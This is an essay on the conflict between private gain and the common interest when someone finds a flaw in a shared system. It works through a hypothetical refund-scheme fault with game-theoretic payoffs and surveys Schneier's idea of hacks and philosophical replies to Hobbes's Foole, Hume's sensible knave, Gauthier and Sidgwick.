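# Exploiting or Repairing a Flawed System: Private Gain against the Common Interest

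## What is the conflict between private and social utility here?

Someone who finds a flaw in a system that many people rely on can often exploit it for personal gain. They can also often benefit everyone else by removing the flaw or reporting it to someone who can. Economists, game theorists, moral philosophers and computer-security researchers have written about parts of this situation, usually under other headings such as free riding, the tragedy of the commons, tax avoidance or hacking.

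A system here means a set of rules, institutions or machinery that many people rely on and that works only if most of them use it as its makers intended. Examples include tax codes, insurance funds, airline loyalty programmes and banking software. A flaw is a feature of a system that lets someone gain in a way that defeats the system's purpose. It is called a vulnerability if it lets someone break software's security, and a loophole if it lets someone follow the wording of written rules while defeating their purpose.

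Many defects are not flaws in this sense. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes a typo in the 2017 US tax law that classed military death benefits as earned income and left bereaved families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody could use the typo to pay less tax, so Schneier considers it a bug, not a vulnerability. It did harm, but no one had to choose between profiting from it and repairing it.

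Private utility is how good an outcome is for the agent who chooses. Social utility is how good it is for everyone affected, including the agent, so money that moves from other people to the agent is not in itself a social loss. Private and social utility diverge because of externalities, which are costs or benefits of an act that fall on people other than the one who acts. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the economics of shared resources gives the standard argument that each user weighs private benefits against private costs and so neglects the harm to others.

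The finder of a flaw has up to four options. She can exploit it for her own gain. She can abstain, leaving it unused and unrepaired. She can repair it, either by removing it herself or by reporting it to those who can. If she has some power over the system, as a legislator, a board member or a large customer might, she can also entrench a flaw she profits from, by using that power to keep it open. In the worked example below, abstaining is nearly as harmful as exploiting, though it may seem neutral.

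### The prisoner's dilemma, and where it stops fitting

The usual model for a clash between private and common interest is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Albert Tucker then supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

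The political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, describes a version of this conflict in which two herders share a meadow. The meadow can feed a certain number of animals well. Each herder can graze half that number (cooperate) or as many as he can sell at a profit (defect). The table gives their profits, herder A's first.

| | B keeps to his half | B grazes without limit |
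|---|---|---|
| A keeps to his half | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| A grazes without limit | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A earns 11 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and earn nothing. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation would give each of them 10, but it is not an equilibrium because either herder could gain 1 more by defecting. The externality is the 11 that his neighbour would then lose.

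With many parties, the same structure tends to produce free riding, which means benefiting from a joint effort without contributing one's share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation arises when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, when members give up more by contributing than their own contribution returns to them, and when one member's choice has little effect on the rest. In 1916, Vilfredo Pareto described a case in which the joint effort is to refrain from some act. If only one person does it, the community loses very little, while that person gains far more than his own share of the loss.

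A flaw in a shared system calls for both the restraint not to exploit it and the effort to report it. Someone who leaves the flaw unused but doesn't report it has made only half the contribution needed, and possibly the less important half.

The model fits the finder of a flaw badly in two respects. Both herders know they face the same temptation, whereas the other users of a flawed system typically do not know there is anything to decide. They keep cooperating out of ignorance, and the outcome depends on one person's choice.

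The other difference is that she can also change the rules of the game. Ostrom objected to using the prisoner's dilemma as a guide to policy because the prisoners, being in jail, cannot change the district attorney's terms, and analysts then assume that herders and fishers are equally stuck, when many are not. In Alanya, Turkey, where competition for the best fishing spots had sometimes turned violent, the fishers spent more than a decade working out a rotation. They draw lots for named sites each September, then each moves along one site a day. Anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will run into the fisher whose turn it is.

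The economist James Buchanan built a research programme on the distinction between choosing within rules and choosing the rules themselves. In *The domain of constitutional economics*, Buchanan (1990) explains that ordinary economics studies choices within constraints it takes as given, while constitutional economics studies the choice of constraints. The Fraser Institute (2023), summarising his work, uses his comparison with sport, in which people play a game within its rules but also choose those rules. Most people do these things at different times and in different roles. Someone who finds a flaw faces both options in one decision, because they can exploit it within the existing rules or repair it by changing them. Among the remedies for free riding listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repair is like fencing the commons, because it removes the tempting option, whereas a penalty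 would only make it less attractive.

Entrenching is also a choice of rules, and it shows that the power to choose rules may not serve the common interest. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan admit to "a mixture of admiration and envy" for clever strategists who turn existing rules to their own advantage, but regret that so many people copy them.

### A fault in a refund scheme

In a hypothetical scheme, 10,000 members pay into a common fund, and the refund procedure has a fault. One member discovers that she can use it to draw 600 a year. Doing so would cost the scheme 900 a year, the 600 it pays her plus 300 in handling. While the fault stays open, there is also a 1% chance each year that other people find it and cause a loss of 200,000, whether or not she exploits it. Reporting the fault would take her time and trouble worth 20, and the scheme would then close it at once.

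If she exploits the fault for a year, she receives 600. As a member, she also bears one ten-thousandth of the scheme's losses. Her share is 0.09 for the 900 the scheme loses (600 paid to her and 300 in handling) and 0.20 for the expected loss of 2,000 (1% of 200,000). Her private gain is therefore 599.71, or about 600. The social result is −2,300, because her 600 cancels against the 600 the scheme pays out, leaving the 300 in handling and the expected loss of 2,000.

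If she abstains, she loses only her 0.20 share of the risk. The scheme still carries the whole risk, so the social result is −2,000. If she reports, she loses 20 and nobody else loses anything.

| | Her own result | Everyone else's | Social result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | +600 | −2,900 | −2,300 |
| Abstain | 0 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Report | −20 | 0 | −20 |

Her private utility is highest if she exploits the flaw, lower if she abstains, and lowest if she reports it. The social ranking is the reverse. Abstaining does 87% of the social damage that exploiting does, because most of the damage comes from the open fault, not from her use of it.

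Punishment alone would not solve the problem. An expected penalty of more than 600 would stop her exploiting the fault, but she would then abstain, and the social result would improve by only 300. Gaining the remaining 1,980 requires her to report the fault. A reward slightly above 20 would be enough to get her to do so with the penalty in place, but without it the reward would have to exceed 620, even counting only a single year.

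The scheme also contains a prisoner's dilemma, which would arise if every member learned of the fault. Leaving aside the 200,000, a member who exploited the fault alone would gain about 600. If nobody exploited it, everyone would stay at 0. If all of them drew 600, each would also bear a cost of 900 and end up 300 down. A member who held back while all the others drew would lose about 900. These results rank in the same order as the herders' 11, 10, 0 and −1. Members' ignorance of the fault protects the scheme at present, but the finder already knows about it.

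#### What the result depends on

The 1% is a guess, as such a figure would be in life, and the social results are sensitive to it.

| Yearly chance that others find the fault | Exploit | Abstain | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −300 | 0 | −20 |
| 0.01% | −320 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.1% | −500 | −200 | −20 |
| 1% | −2,300 | −2,000 | −20 |
| 5% | −10,300 | −10,000 | −20 |

If the risk from others is below one in 10,000 a year, abstaining is socially the best choice, because reporting would cost more than the expected harm it prevents. The threshold is lower for a fault that would otherwise stay open for years, since she pays the 20 once and the risk returns annually. Over ten years, it falls to about one in 100,000 a year. Exploiting is always 300 worse than abstaining, so it is never socially best. The claim that abstaining is almost as bad therefore holds only when the expected harm from others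 is much larger than 300. At a risk of 0.1%, abstaining does 40% of the damage of exploiting, which gives more support to the usual intuition that there is a real moral difference between them.

Her private ranking does not change. Her share of a loss of 200,000 is 20, which equals the cost of reporting, so even if the loss were certain to come this year, she would have no selfish reason to prefer a report to silence. This is because the scheme is so large. In a scheme of fewer than 100 members, with the other figures unchanged, her share of the expected loss would exceed 20, and reporting would be better for her than abstaining. If several members knew of the fault, though, each would still rather that someone else reported it, a situation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the volunteer's dilemma. Exploiting would leave her worse off than reporting only in a scheme of four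 members or fewer.

Reporting the fault remains the best option for society even if some of the other assumptions are relaxed. The 200,000 is treated as pure loss, but other people who exploited the fault would gain part of it. If they kept two-thirds, as she does of her own 900, the social results would be −967, −667 and −20, in the same order. The report doesn't have to be certain to work either, since anything better than a 1% chance of closing the fault justifies its cost of 20.

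The assumption that her use leaves the risk unchanged is weaker. If her claims leave a trail that others can follow, and the risk doubles to 2%, society loses 4,300 if she exploits the fault and less than half that if she abstains. Her use could also lower the risk, because the scheme's staff may notice odd claims. If the claims gave staff more than a 15% chance of closing the fault before anyone else found it, exploiting it would be better for society than abstaining, though still far worse than reporting it.

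The calculation is also based on a unit of money being worth the same to everyone. If she is poor and the other members are comfortable, her 600 may do more good than their 900. Money would have to be worth more than one and a half times as much to her as to them for exploiting to be better than abstaining, and nearly five times as much for it to be better than reporting.

Finally, the private column assumes that she cares only about her own money, which is true of few people. If she instead gives other members' losses some fraction of the weight she gives her own, she prefers reporting to abstaining when that fraction is above one-hundredth, and reporting to exploiting when it is above roughly a fifth. Abstaining is not her first choice at any fraction. On these numbers, a selfish member exploits the flaw and a moderately decent one reports it, so a member who does neither must have some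 other reason, such as fear of blame or the thought that the fault is none of her business.

### Hacks, including good ones

Schneier would call what the member does a hack, a word he applies well beyond computers. Schneier (2023), in *The Big Idea*, defines a hack as something that a system permits but that its designers neither anticipated nor wanted. Two years earlier he had insisted that hacking is not cheating, because the hacker follows the rules and subverts their intent, but by 2023 he allowed that it is cheating of a sort. He also grants that the definition is subjective, though it plainly covers the refunds, which the procedure pays even though nobody who wrote it meant it to. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, the idea is that people profit by subverting a system's goals without breaking the system. The member also needs the system to keep working, because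 she can draw her 600 only while the others keep paying in.

*A Hacker's Mind (Book Review)* (2023) quotes Schneier's book as saying that a hack subverts a system "at the expense of someone else affected by the system". By that wording, every hack has a negative externality. Yet Schneier also holds that hacks aren't necessarily bad. Both claims can be true, since an act can harm someone and still leave people as a whole better off, so knowing that something is a hack isn't enough to decide whether to stop it.

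His cases support this. Ice-hockey players found that a curved blade gave faster and more accurate shots, which the rules did not address. It made play more dangerous but also more exciting, and it became part of the game. In CNN's *What Peter Thiel and the ‘Pudding Guy’ revealed* (2023), Schneier adds John Entick, an English schoolmaster of the 1760s. Trespass law had until then applied only between citizens. Entick used it against the government, and the court agreed, which made everyone's home more secure. The same article describes how the investor Peter Thiel put less than $2,000 of shares into a type of retirement account meant for middle-class savers and ended up with $5 billion, tax-free. Entick and Thiel both stayed within the law and used it in a way its makers had not foreseen, but they differed in how their actions affected other people.

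So repair is not always best for society, and a finder who closes off every unforeseen use of a system may destroy some of its value. If a flaw is something that defeats the system's purpose, then the curved stick is not a flaw, since exciting play is arguably what hockey is for. But people can then dispute what the purpose is, and those who profit from an unforeseen use have an incentive to define the purpose broadly enough to include it. The refund fault is an easy case because no one could claim that the fund exists to pay one member 600 in error.

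Someone still has to decide which hacks stay. When a Formula 1 team presented a six-wheeled car in 1975, the sport had no rule on the number of wheels, and its governing body later fixed the number at four. Other systems have no such body, or have one that interested parties can influence. Schneier, in *A Hacker's Mind*, argues that the wealthy are better at finding hacks, since they can buy the expertise, and better at turning them into normal practice, since they can influence the people who decide. This influence entrenches hacks. If the member of the refund scheme had a seat on its rules committee, she could talk her colleagues out of an audit that would have exposed the fault. Five more years of the fault would then bring her 3,000 and cost the membership as a whole, herself included, about 11,500.

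The numbers do not settle what it is rational for her to do, what it is right for her to do, or who must repair the fault, and these are separate questions. Hobbes and Hume both wrestled with whether a person has any reason to pass up a gain that nobody will detect. Even if she has no such reason, taking the 600 may still be wrong, though the resulting loss of 900 is only 0.09 units per member and the rules may allow it. One possible objection is that she would be treating the people who keep the scheme going unfairly. It is harder to say whether she has a duty to report the fault. She did not create it and does not run the scheme, but the managers who run it cannot repair a fault they do not know about. People who find software vulnerabilities are often in her position, except that they may also be able to sell what they know.

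## Is it irrational to pass up a gain that nobody will detect?

Most participants in this debate call an act rational if it serves the agent's own interests at least as well as any alternative. By that standard, the member who finds the refund fault seems irrational if she leaves the money alone. Some philosophers reply that exploiting a flaw harms her in ways she has overlooked. Others think the standard is wrong, or that she should apply it to her character rather than to each act.

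### Gyges, the Foole and the sensible knave

In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon challenges Socrates with a story. A shepherd called Gyges finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting inwards. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would behave no better, and that if he never used it, onlookers would privately think him "a most wretched idiot". He argues that people agree to laws because they fear suffering injustice more than they want to commit it, so someone who is safe from retaliation has no reason to keep the agreement.

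Glaucon also wants to take away the usual reward for honesty, so he asks Socrates whether an unjust man whom everyone believes to be just is happier than a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust. *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf, 2009) sums up Socrates' eventual answer as the claim that injustice corrupts the soul and that nothing worse can happen to a person. A finder who believes this has a conclusive reason to leave the money alone even when nobody is watching, but one who doesn't will ask why the state of her soul should outweigh 600.

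Thomas Hobbes needed a different answer, because he derived his laws of nature from self-preservation. Chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651; in modern spelling, Standard Ebooks' *Of Other Laws of Nature*) introduces a "Foole" who says that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants, agreements in which at least one party promises to do something later, and that they call it unjust to break them. But he denies that breaking a covenant is against reason when the breaker gains by it. His case is strongest when the other party has already done their part, because the breaker then has everything the covenant could bring him.

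Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, so a society will accept or keep him only by mistake. He cannot reasonably count on that mistake, so breaking the covenant is unwise even if he happens to gain from it.

The weak point in Hobbes's reply is the word "declares", because someone who cheats in secret declares nothing. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, separates the overt Fool, who announces his policy, from the covert one, and cites Gregory Kavka's objection that a breach is prudent if the gain is large enough and discovery unlikely enough. Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, argues that Hobbes noticed, while working on *Leviathan*, that his reply covers only contract-breakers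 whom others can publicly identify. The reply also relies on very high stakes. Even a small risk of exclusion may outweigh a large gain if exclusion means death, but someone expelled from an airline's loyalty programme only has to pay for her flights.

David Hume, in *Conclusion*, the last section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), describes a character much closer to the finder of a flaw. His "sensible knave" accepts that honesty is usually the best policy, and he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". He thinks one dishonest act may add a good deal to his fortune without much harm to the social order. He doesn't want to overthrow society or seize a kingdom and, like Schneier's hackers, he needs the system to go on working.

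Hume admits that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that satisfies him. He instead describes what the knave loses. Honest people feel an aversion to treachery that no profit can outweigh, and they value peace of mind and a clear conscience. Knaves who mean to cheat in moderation meet a temptation too large to resist and lose their reputations. Even those who succeed have given up a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

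Pigden, in *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, finds that the appeal to honest feelings is close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that people who care more about doing right than about money care more about doing right than about money. Hume's warning about temptation is true of many knaves, but it only advises them to be careful. It has even less force against someone who can profit from a single fault without cheating repeatedly. The remark about gewgaws assumes that the money will be spent on luxuries. A finder who is behind on her rent could agree with everything Hume says about conversation, study and the beauties of nature, and still want the 600.

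Allan says in *Answering the Free-Rider* that Hume also tends to pose a false choice between always obeying the rules of justice and having no such rules. The knave wants the rules to exist and other people to follow them. David Gauthier and Stephen Darwall think the knave exposes an inconsistency in Hume's account of justice, while Baldwin (2004), in *Hume's knave and the interests of justice*, argues that the account can stand unchanged. Hume seems not to have worried much about the knave, because he thought most people have the feelings the knave lacks. As Pigden points out, he also wanted political institutions designed as if everyone were a knave. That is sensible advice for the managers of a refund scheme, but it gives someone who finds a flaw in the scheme no reason not to exploit it.

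### Repeated dealings

Hobbes and Hume agree that a cheat puts her future at risk, and it is possible to work out how much of a deterrent this is. Suppose that membership of a scheme is worth *b* a year to the finder, that exploiting the flaw once would bring her *g*, and that the scheme detects her with probability *d* and then expels her. She discounts the future, so that a benefit one year away is worth only *B* times as much to her as the same benefit now, with *B* between 0 and 1. Her future membership is then worth *bB* for next year, *bB*² for the year after and so on, which adds up to *bB*/(1 − *B*). Exploiting does not pay if

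*d* × *B* × *b* / (1 − *B*) ≥ *g*.

If *b* is 100 and *B* is 0.9, her future membership is worth 900, so a gain of 600 is not worth taking if the chance of detection is at least two-thirds. This threshold depends heavily on how much she cares about the future.

| Discount factor *B* | Value of future membership | Chance of detection needed to deter her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | no chance is high enough |
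| 0.9 | 900 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 1,900 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 6% |

The factor can also reflect the chance that the relationship will end for other reasons. Robson gives the example of a man with three months to live who can cheat on a contract undetected. Cheating looks prudent for him, and a member who plans to leave the scheme next month is in much the same position.

Other penalties lower the threshold. If the scheme also made the finder repay the 600, a 40% chance of detection would be enough to deter her at a discount factor of 0.9. But if nobody is watching her, the chance may be 1% or less. At 1%, and with no repayment, membership would have to be worth about 6,700 a year to deter her. If the chance were zero, no future benefit would deter her.

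If she keeps using the flaw, her total gains grow, and so does her chance of being caught. At a 10% risk each year, the chance that the scheme detects her within ten years is 65%. But if she exploits the flaw every year until the scheme expels her, her benefits have an expected present value of about 3,700, compared with 1,000 for honest membership. The threshold for *d* is still two-thirds, because she faces the same choice every year.

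This weakens one of Robson's two defences of Hobbes. Robson argues that a person's first betrayals bring deep guilt, and that if she becomes hardened to it, she will cheat more often and so run a greater total risk of detection. The growing risk matters only if hardening also makes her careless or leads her to cheat for smaller sums. The appeal to guilt is more promising because it doesn't depend on detection. If the finder would feel as bad about taking the 600 as about losing 600, taking it is not in her interest, even with no risk. But this gives a reason only to people who would feel guilty, a limit it shares with Hume's reply.

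Robson's other defence is that a Fool who judges other people by himself will come to a painfully bleak view of how far he can trust them. This may be true of a habitual cheat, but someone who finds a fault in the system has less reason to distrust the other members, since she knows they have not had her opportunity.

Vanderschraaf restates Hobbes's and Hume's argument as a strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Members of a community cooperate with anyone who has never cheated a cooperator and refuse to cooperate with anyone who has, so a cheat makes one large gain and nothing afterwards. If honest dealing is worth 1 each time, honesty is better for anyone who expects the number of dealings to exceed one plus the extra gain from cheating. If honesty brings 100 a year and cheating brings an extra 600 once, that means more than seven years. The calculation assumes that everybody learns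 who cheated.

Under these conditions, universal honesty is a Nash equilibrium. This is less than Hobbes wanted to prove, because the game has many other equilibria, including one where nobody ever cooperates. The best strategy also depends on why the others are honest. They may be ready to punish a cheat, or they may cooperate whatever happens, and both kinds of people behave the same way until someone cheats. Vanderschraaf notes that the best strategy against people who cooperate whatever happens is to cheat every time. The members of the refund scheme keep paying because they don't know about the fault, so the finder is in effect dealing with people of this kind.

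Kavka and Brian Skyrms raised another difficulty. Suppose everyone knows that there can be at most a million dealings, and knows that the others know it. In the last one, nobody has future dealings to protect, so everyone cheats. Cheating in the one before it therefore can't change what follows, so everyone cheats there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier dealing. Real people rarely share such knowledge, and not knowing when their dealings will end helps them cooperate.

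Too little knowledge is also a problem, because people can punish cheats only if they can identify them. In a computer model by Richard Gaylord and Louis D'Andria, agents exchanged blacklists of cheats when they met, and those who cooperated only with the innocent did better than the cheats. But no agent in that model lied, and when Vanderschraaf allowed cheats to blacklist their victims, the cheats did better. He concludes that communities need institutions that make reputations reliable, such as the credit bureaus that let a shop accept a stranger's card. Such institutions cannot help when a flaw leaves no record of who used it.

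### The Invisible Foole

Vanderschraaf then gives the Foole the ring of Gyges. The ring lets him make an agreement while looking like someone else and vanish when his turn comes to do his part, leaving the community to punish the wrong person. He cares only about goods such as money and labour, so he doesn't worry about guilt or corrupting his soul. Vanderschraaf points out that a mugger in disguise or a thief with a stolen card number comes fairly close to having such a ring.

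One reply is that the ring might stop working. Vanderschraaf describes a community that forgives an ordinary cheat who makes amends but never forgives anyone it discovers to have used a ring. If the chance of discovery in each period is high enough, and people care enough about the future, the Invisible Foole does better to be honest. Someone who exploits a flaw in a refund procedure should take this seriously, since an auditor may arrive in five years and read payment records that nobody reads today. But she then faces a delayed risk of detection, and the Foole can always insist that his ring will never fail.

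For that case Vanderschraaf proposes indirect punishment, in which people who cannot identify the cheat stop cooperating with anyone. Each time a member of the community meets a cheat, there is some chance that she loses patience and never cooperates again. She then lets other people down, and some of them stop cooperating too. A few thefts can in this way destroy the cooperation that the thief depended on. Vanderschraaf reports a proof that, if people care enough about the future, it is an equilibrium for everyone to follow this strategy, and in that equilibrium the Invisible Foole loses by cheating.

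The calculation for repeated dealings applies here if *d* becomes the chance that one use of the flaw leads to a collapse. With the same figures, that chance would again have to be two-thirds. It seems unlikely to be anywhere near that high for a small flaw in a large scheme. In Vanderschraaf's model, the victim always knows that somebody has cheated him, even if he doesn't know who. Members of the refund scheme who lose 0.09 each notice nothing, so nobody loses patience. A collapse is more likely if the flaw becomes public but the culprit remains unknown, because members who hear that somebody has been drawing money for years may well stop paying in.

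Indirect punishment gives the finder a selfish interest in repair. If the flaw stays open, other people may find it and ruin a scheme whose future is worth 900 to her. Reporting it at a cost of 20 would then be better for her than abstaining if the report lowered the chance of collapse by a little over two percentage points. Exploiting the flaw would usually still benefit her more than reporting or abstaining.

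Vanderschraaf doesn't claim to have refuted the Invisible Foole. The Foole has no particular reason to expect that the people he meets will punish so relentlessly, and Vanderschraaf calls the historical examples of fallen tyrants "thin anecdotal evidence". He concludes that someone with a ring can have prudent reasons to be just if the people around him react in the right way. A finder has little to fear from other people if nobody watches him and nobody feels the effects of his thefts.

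### Constrained maximization

David Gauthier thought this whole line of reply missed the Foole's mistake. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that the Foole should ask which disposition benefits him, rather than whether each act does. As Zenzinger explains in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Gauthier believed Hobbes should have called it rational to keep an agreement whenever being disposed to keep it benefits a person, even if keeping it does not.

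Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for herself in each choice. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, so long as the result is reasonably fair and beneficial, and protects herself against everyone else. She keeps her side of the bargain even if cheating would be better for her in the long run, so she is not just taking a longer view of her interests.

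If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, the case for constraint would be easy to make. Constrained agents would cooperate with one another and refuse to deal with straightforward ones, who would never find anybody to exploit. People cannot read each other this well, so Gauthier assumes that they guess correctly some of the time. In his example, an agent gets 1 if she exploits a cooperator, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if neither does, and 0 if the other party exploits her. The argument uses three quantities:

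- *r* is the share of constrained agents in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained agents who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained agent takes a straightforward one for a cooperator, while he sees that he can exploit her.

Either kind of agent can count on 1/3 from not cooperating. A constrained agent meets another with probability *r*, and with probability *p* they cooperate, which gives her an extra 1/3. She meets a straightforward agent with probability 1 − *r*, and with probability *q* he exploits her, which costs her 1/3. Her expected result is

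1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward agent does better than 1/3 only by exploiting a constrained one, which gives him an extra 2/3. His expected result is

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The first is larger when *rp* exceeds (1 + *r*)*q*, or in other words when *p*/*q* exceeds (*r* + 1)/*r*.

| Share of constrained agents *r* | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 |
| 1/4 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| almost everyone | 2 |

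If half the population is constrained, constrained agents recognise each other 60% of the time, and cheats exploit them 20% of the time, then both dispositions yield an average payoff of 0.4. If people get any better at spotting cheats, constraint yields a higher average payoff than cheating. Gauthier therefore thought that people who want the benefits of cooperation have good reason to become better judges of character.

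The condition is hard to meet for someone who finds a flaw in a large system. An insurance fund admits anyone who pays the premium, without checking whether she is disposed to exploit a faulty refund procedure. An honest disposition gives her no advantage with the fund because exploiters get in as easily as honest members. This makes *p* and *q* equal, so their ratio is 1, but constraint requires a ratio above 2 even where almost everyone is constrained.

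Passing up the gain may still benefit her elsewhere. Friends, employers and business partners form opinions of her character, and they may offer her opportunities because she seems trustworthy. If she cannot be trustworthy with them while cheating the fund, she gives up the 600 but gains more overall from being trustworthy. Allan attributes a similar argument to John Mackie, who held that people often have to choose between whole practices because they can't foresee consequences well enough to pick out the profitable exceptions.

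Allan doubts that human character is so consistent. Environmentalists drop litter, and a convicted thief can be a loving father and a dependable friend. If the finder can be honest with people who know her and dishonest with an anonymous fund, she will gain more than she would by always being honest. She may overestimate how well she can keep the two apart, and people who believe they have found a safe exception are probably wrong quite often. That is a good reason for caution in doubtful cases, but a much weaker one in the rare case where the finder has good evidence that nobody will ever know.

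### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Even if honesty is the best disposition to have, some honest acts may still be irrational. Suppose the finder has become a constrained maximizer for good reasons and now has the refund form in front of her. Gauthier says she acts rationally in leaving it blank. A critic can say that leaving it blank is a mistake, though an unavoidable consequence of having a useful trait.

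Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), had already described cases that support the critic. In one, adapted from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time. He raves, begs the robber to go ahead, and cannot respond to threats, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit says that taking the drug was rational but that the man's actions under its influence are not. If he is right, an act can be irrational even when it was rational to acquire the disposition that led to it.

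Parfit made the same point with an example about threats. Someone may benefit from becoming the kind of person who always carries out his threats, because others will then give in. But if another person refuses to give in, and carrying out the threat would blow up the island they both live on, it is very hard to believe that the threatener should do it because the disposition was likely to benefit him.

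Gauthier argued that a theory of rationality should be judged by how well people do if they follow it. Someone who reconsiders every commitment when the time comes to keep it will miss benefits that go to people who don't, and he saw no reason to call the more successful way of reasoning irrational. He later qualified this view for threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. Someone who keeps a promise after receiving help with her harvest passes this test, since she would have been worse off without the arrangement, but someone who carries out a threat to blow up the island fails it.

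The revised test deals with Parfit's threats, and it seems to favour honesty in the refund scheme too. A member who leaves the 600 alone is still 100 a year better off than if she had never joined. But the test compares honest membership only with no membership, and the finder also wants to compare it with dishonest membership. Gauthier can dismiss dishonest membership where other people can read her intentions, because they would not have let her in if she intended to be dishonest, but the fund lets everybody in. She also probably found the fault after she joined, in which case she never made a plan about it that she could now be bound to carry out.

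Zenzinger also reports Richmond Campbell's objection that a disposition may not last, since a person could choose constraint, wait for her partner to commit himself, and then switch back. To prevent this, Gauthier has to show that it is rational to give up the ability to switch. Zenzinger suggests he could argue that if it is rational to choose a disposition, it is rational to do whatever is necessary to have it, and that nobody gets the benefits of constraint while remaining free to abandon it. Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, finds a rough version of this idea in Hobbes, whose reply makes sense if read as the claim that it can be prudent to prevent oneself from being fully prudent later.

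Self-binding can make a promise believable to someone who would otherwise refuse to rely on it, but a person who finds a flaw while nobody is watching has nobody to convince. She could still bind herself by reporting the flaw at once, before the temptation grows, and this might be wise if she distrusts her own judgement. A purely self-interested person who stays calm under temptation would only lose money by doing so.

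Browne (2005), in *Morality and rationality*, concludes that Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier all fail to reconcile morality with self-interest. This seems right in the finder's case. Their arguments do show that undetected cheating is prudent less often than cheats suppose, especially among people who deal with each other for years and know each other well. But they mostly don't cover a single safe use of a flaw in a large anonymous system.

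### Sidgwick's dualism, and other meanings of "rational"

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted that self-interest and morality can conflict, and concluded that reason supports both. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that it is rational for each person to seek her own greatest happiness, because the difference between one person and another is real and fundamental. He also thought it evident that, from an impartial point of view, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, so it is rational to seek the greatest happiness of all. He could find no argument that a consistent egoist would have to accept for giving up the first principle in favor of the second. Philosophers call this conflict the dualism of practical reason.

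The two principles would always agree if God, or some moral order in the universe, rewarded people for serving the general good. Sidgwick didn't think that philosophical ethics could prove this. Without that assumption, he believed, reason supports conflicting actions in some cases and provides no way to choose between them.

The finder of a flaw seems to face such a case. Self-interest favors exploiting it, and impartial benevolence favors reporting it. If Sidgwick is right, neither choice is irrational, because each satisfies one of the two rational principles. Neither principle supports leaving the flaw alone and saying nothing, unless the flaw is so unlikely to do harm that a report isn't worth the trouble. Sidgwick's view therefore gives less support to this option, which many people would regard as the respectable compromise, than to either of the others.

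Some philosophers deny that reason has any special connection to self-interest. Hume was one of them, though he also tried to show that virtue pays. In his theory, as Allan explains, people use reason to work out the consequences of their acts, and their desires decide which consequences they want. A finder who cares about the other members therefore makes no mistake in reporting the flaw, even though she loses by it, and neither does a finder who cares only about money and exploits it. Allan argues that other people can still condemn the second finder for having inclinations that are bad for society, but not for reasoning badly.

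In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected to theories that explain every choice by the chooser's own welfare. He distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes one feel worse, from commitment, where one acts to stop it even if doing so lowers one's own welfare. A finder who reports the flaw because she would otherwise worry about the other members acts from sympathy, and reporting it may serve her own interests. If she reports it knowing that keeping the 600 would not have troubled her, she acts from commitment. Her choice is then an error under a theory that counts only her welfare, which Sen considered a fault in the theory.

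Thomas Nagel went further in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing that other people's interests give a person reasons to act whether or not she cares about them. Most people think it irrational to ignore a pain they will suffer next year merely because it isn't happening now. Nagel argued that ignoring a pain because it is someone else's is a similar mistake. Just as prudence requires a person to see the present as one time among many equally real times, altruism requires her to see herself as one person among many equally real people. If he is right, the finder who exploits the flaw overlooks reasons she has, however carefully she has worked out her own advantage.

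An egoist can reply, using Sidgwick's own premise, that the finder herself will suffer next year's pain and regret having ignored it, whereas the other members' losses will never be hers. The argument then depends on how much the difference between persons matters. Nagel's comparison seems to show that an egoist must explain why only her own good counts, but it doesn't show that she must give everyone's good the same weight as her own.

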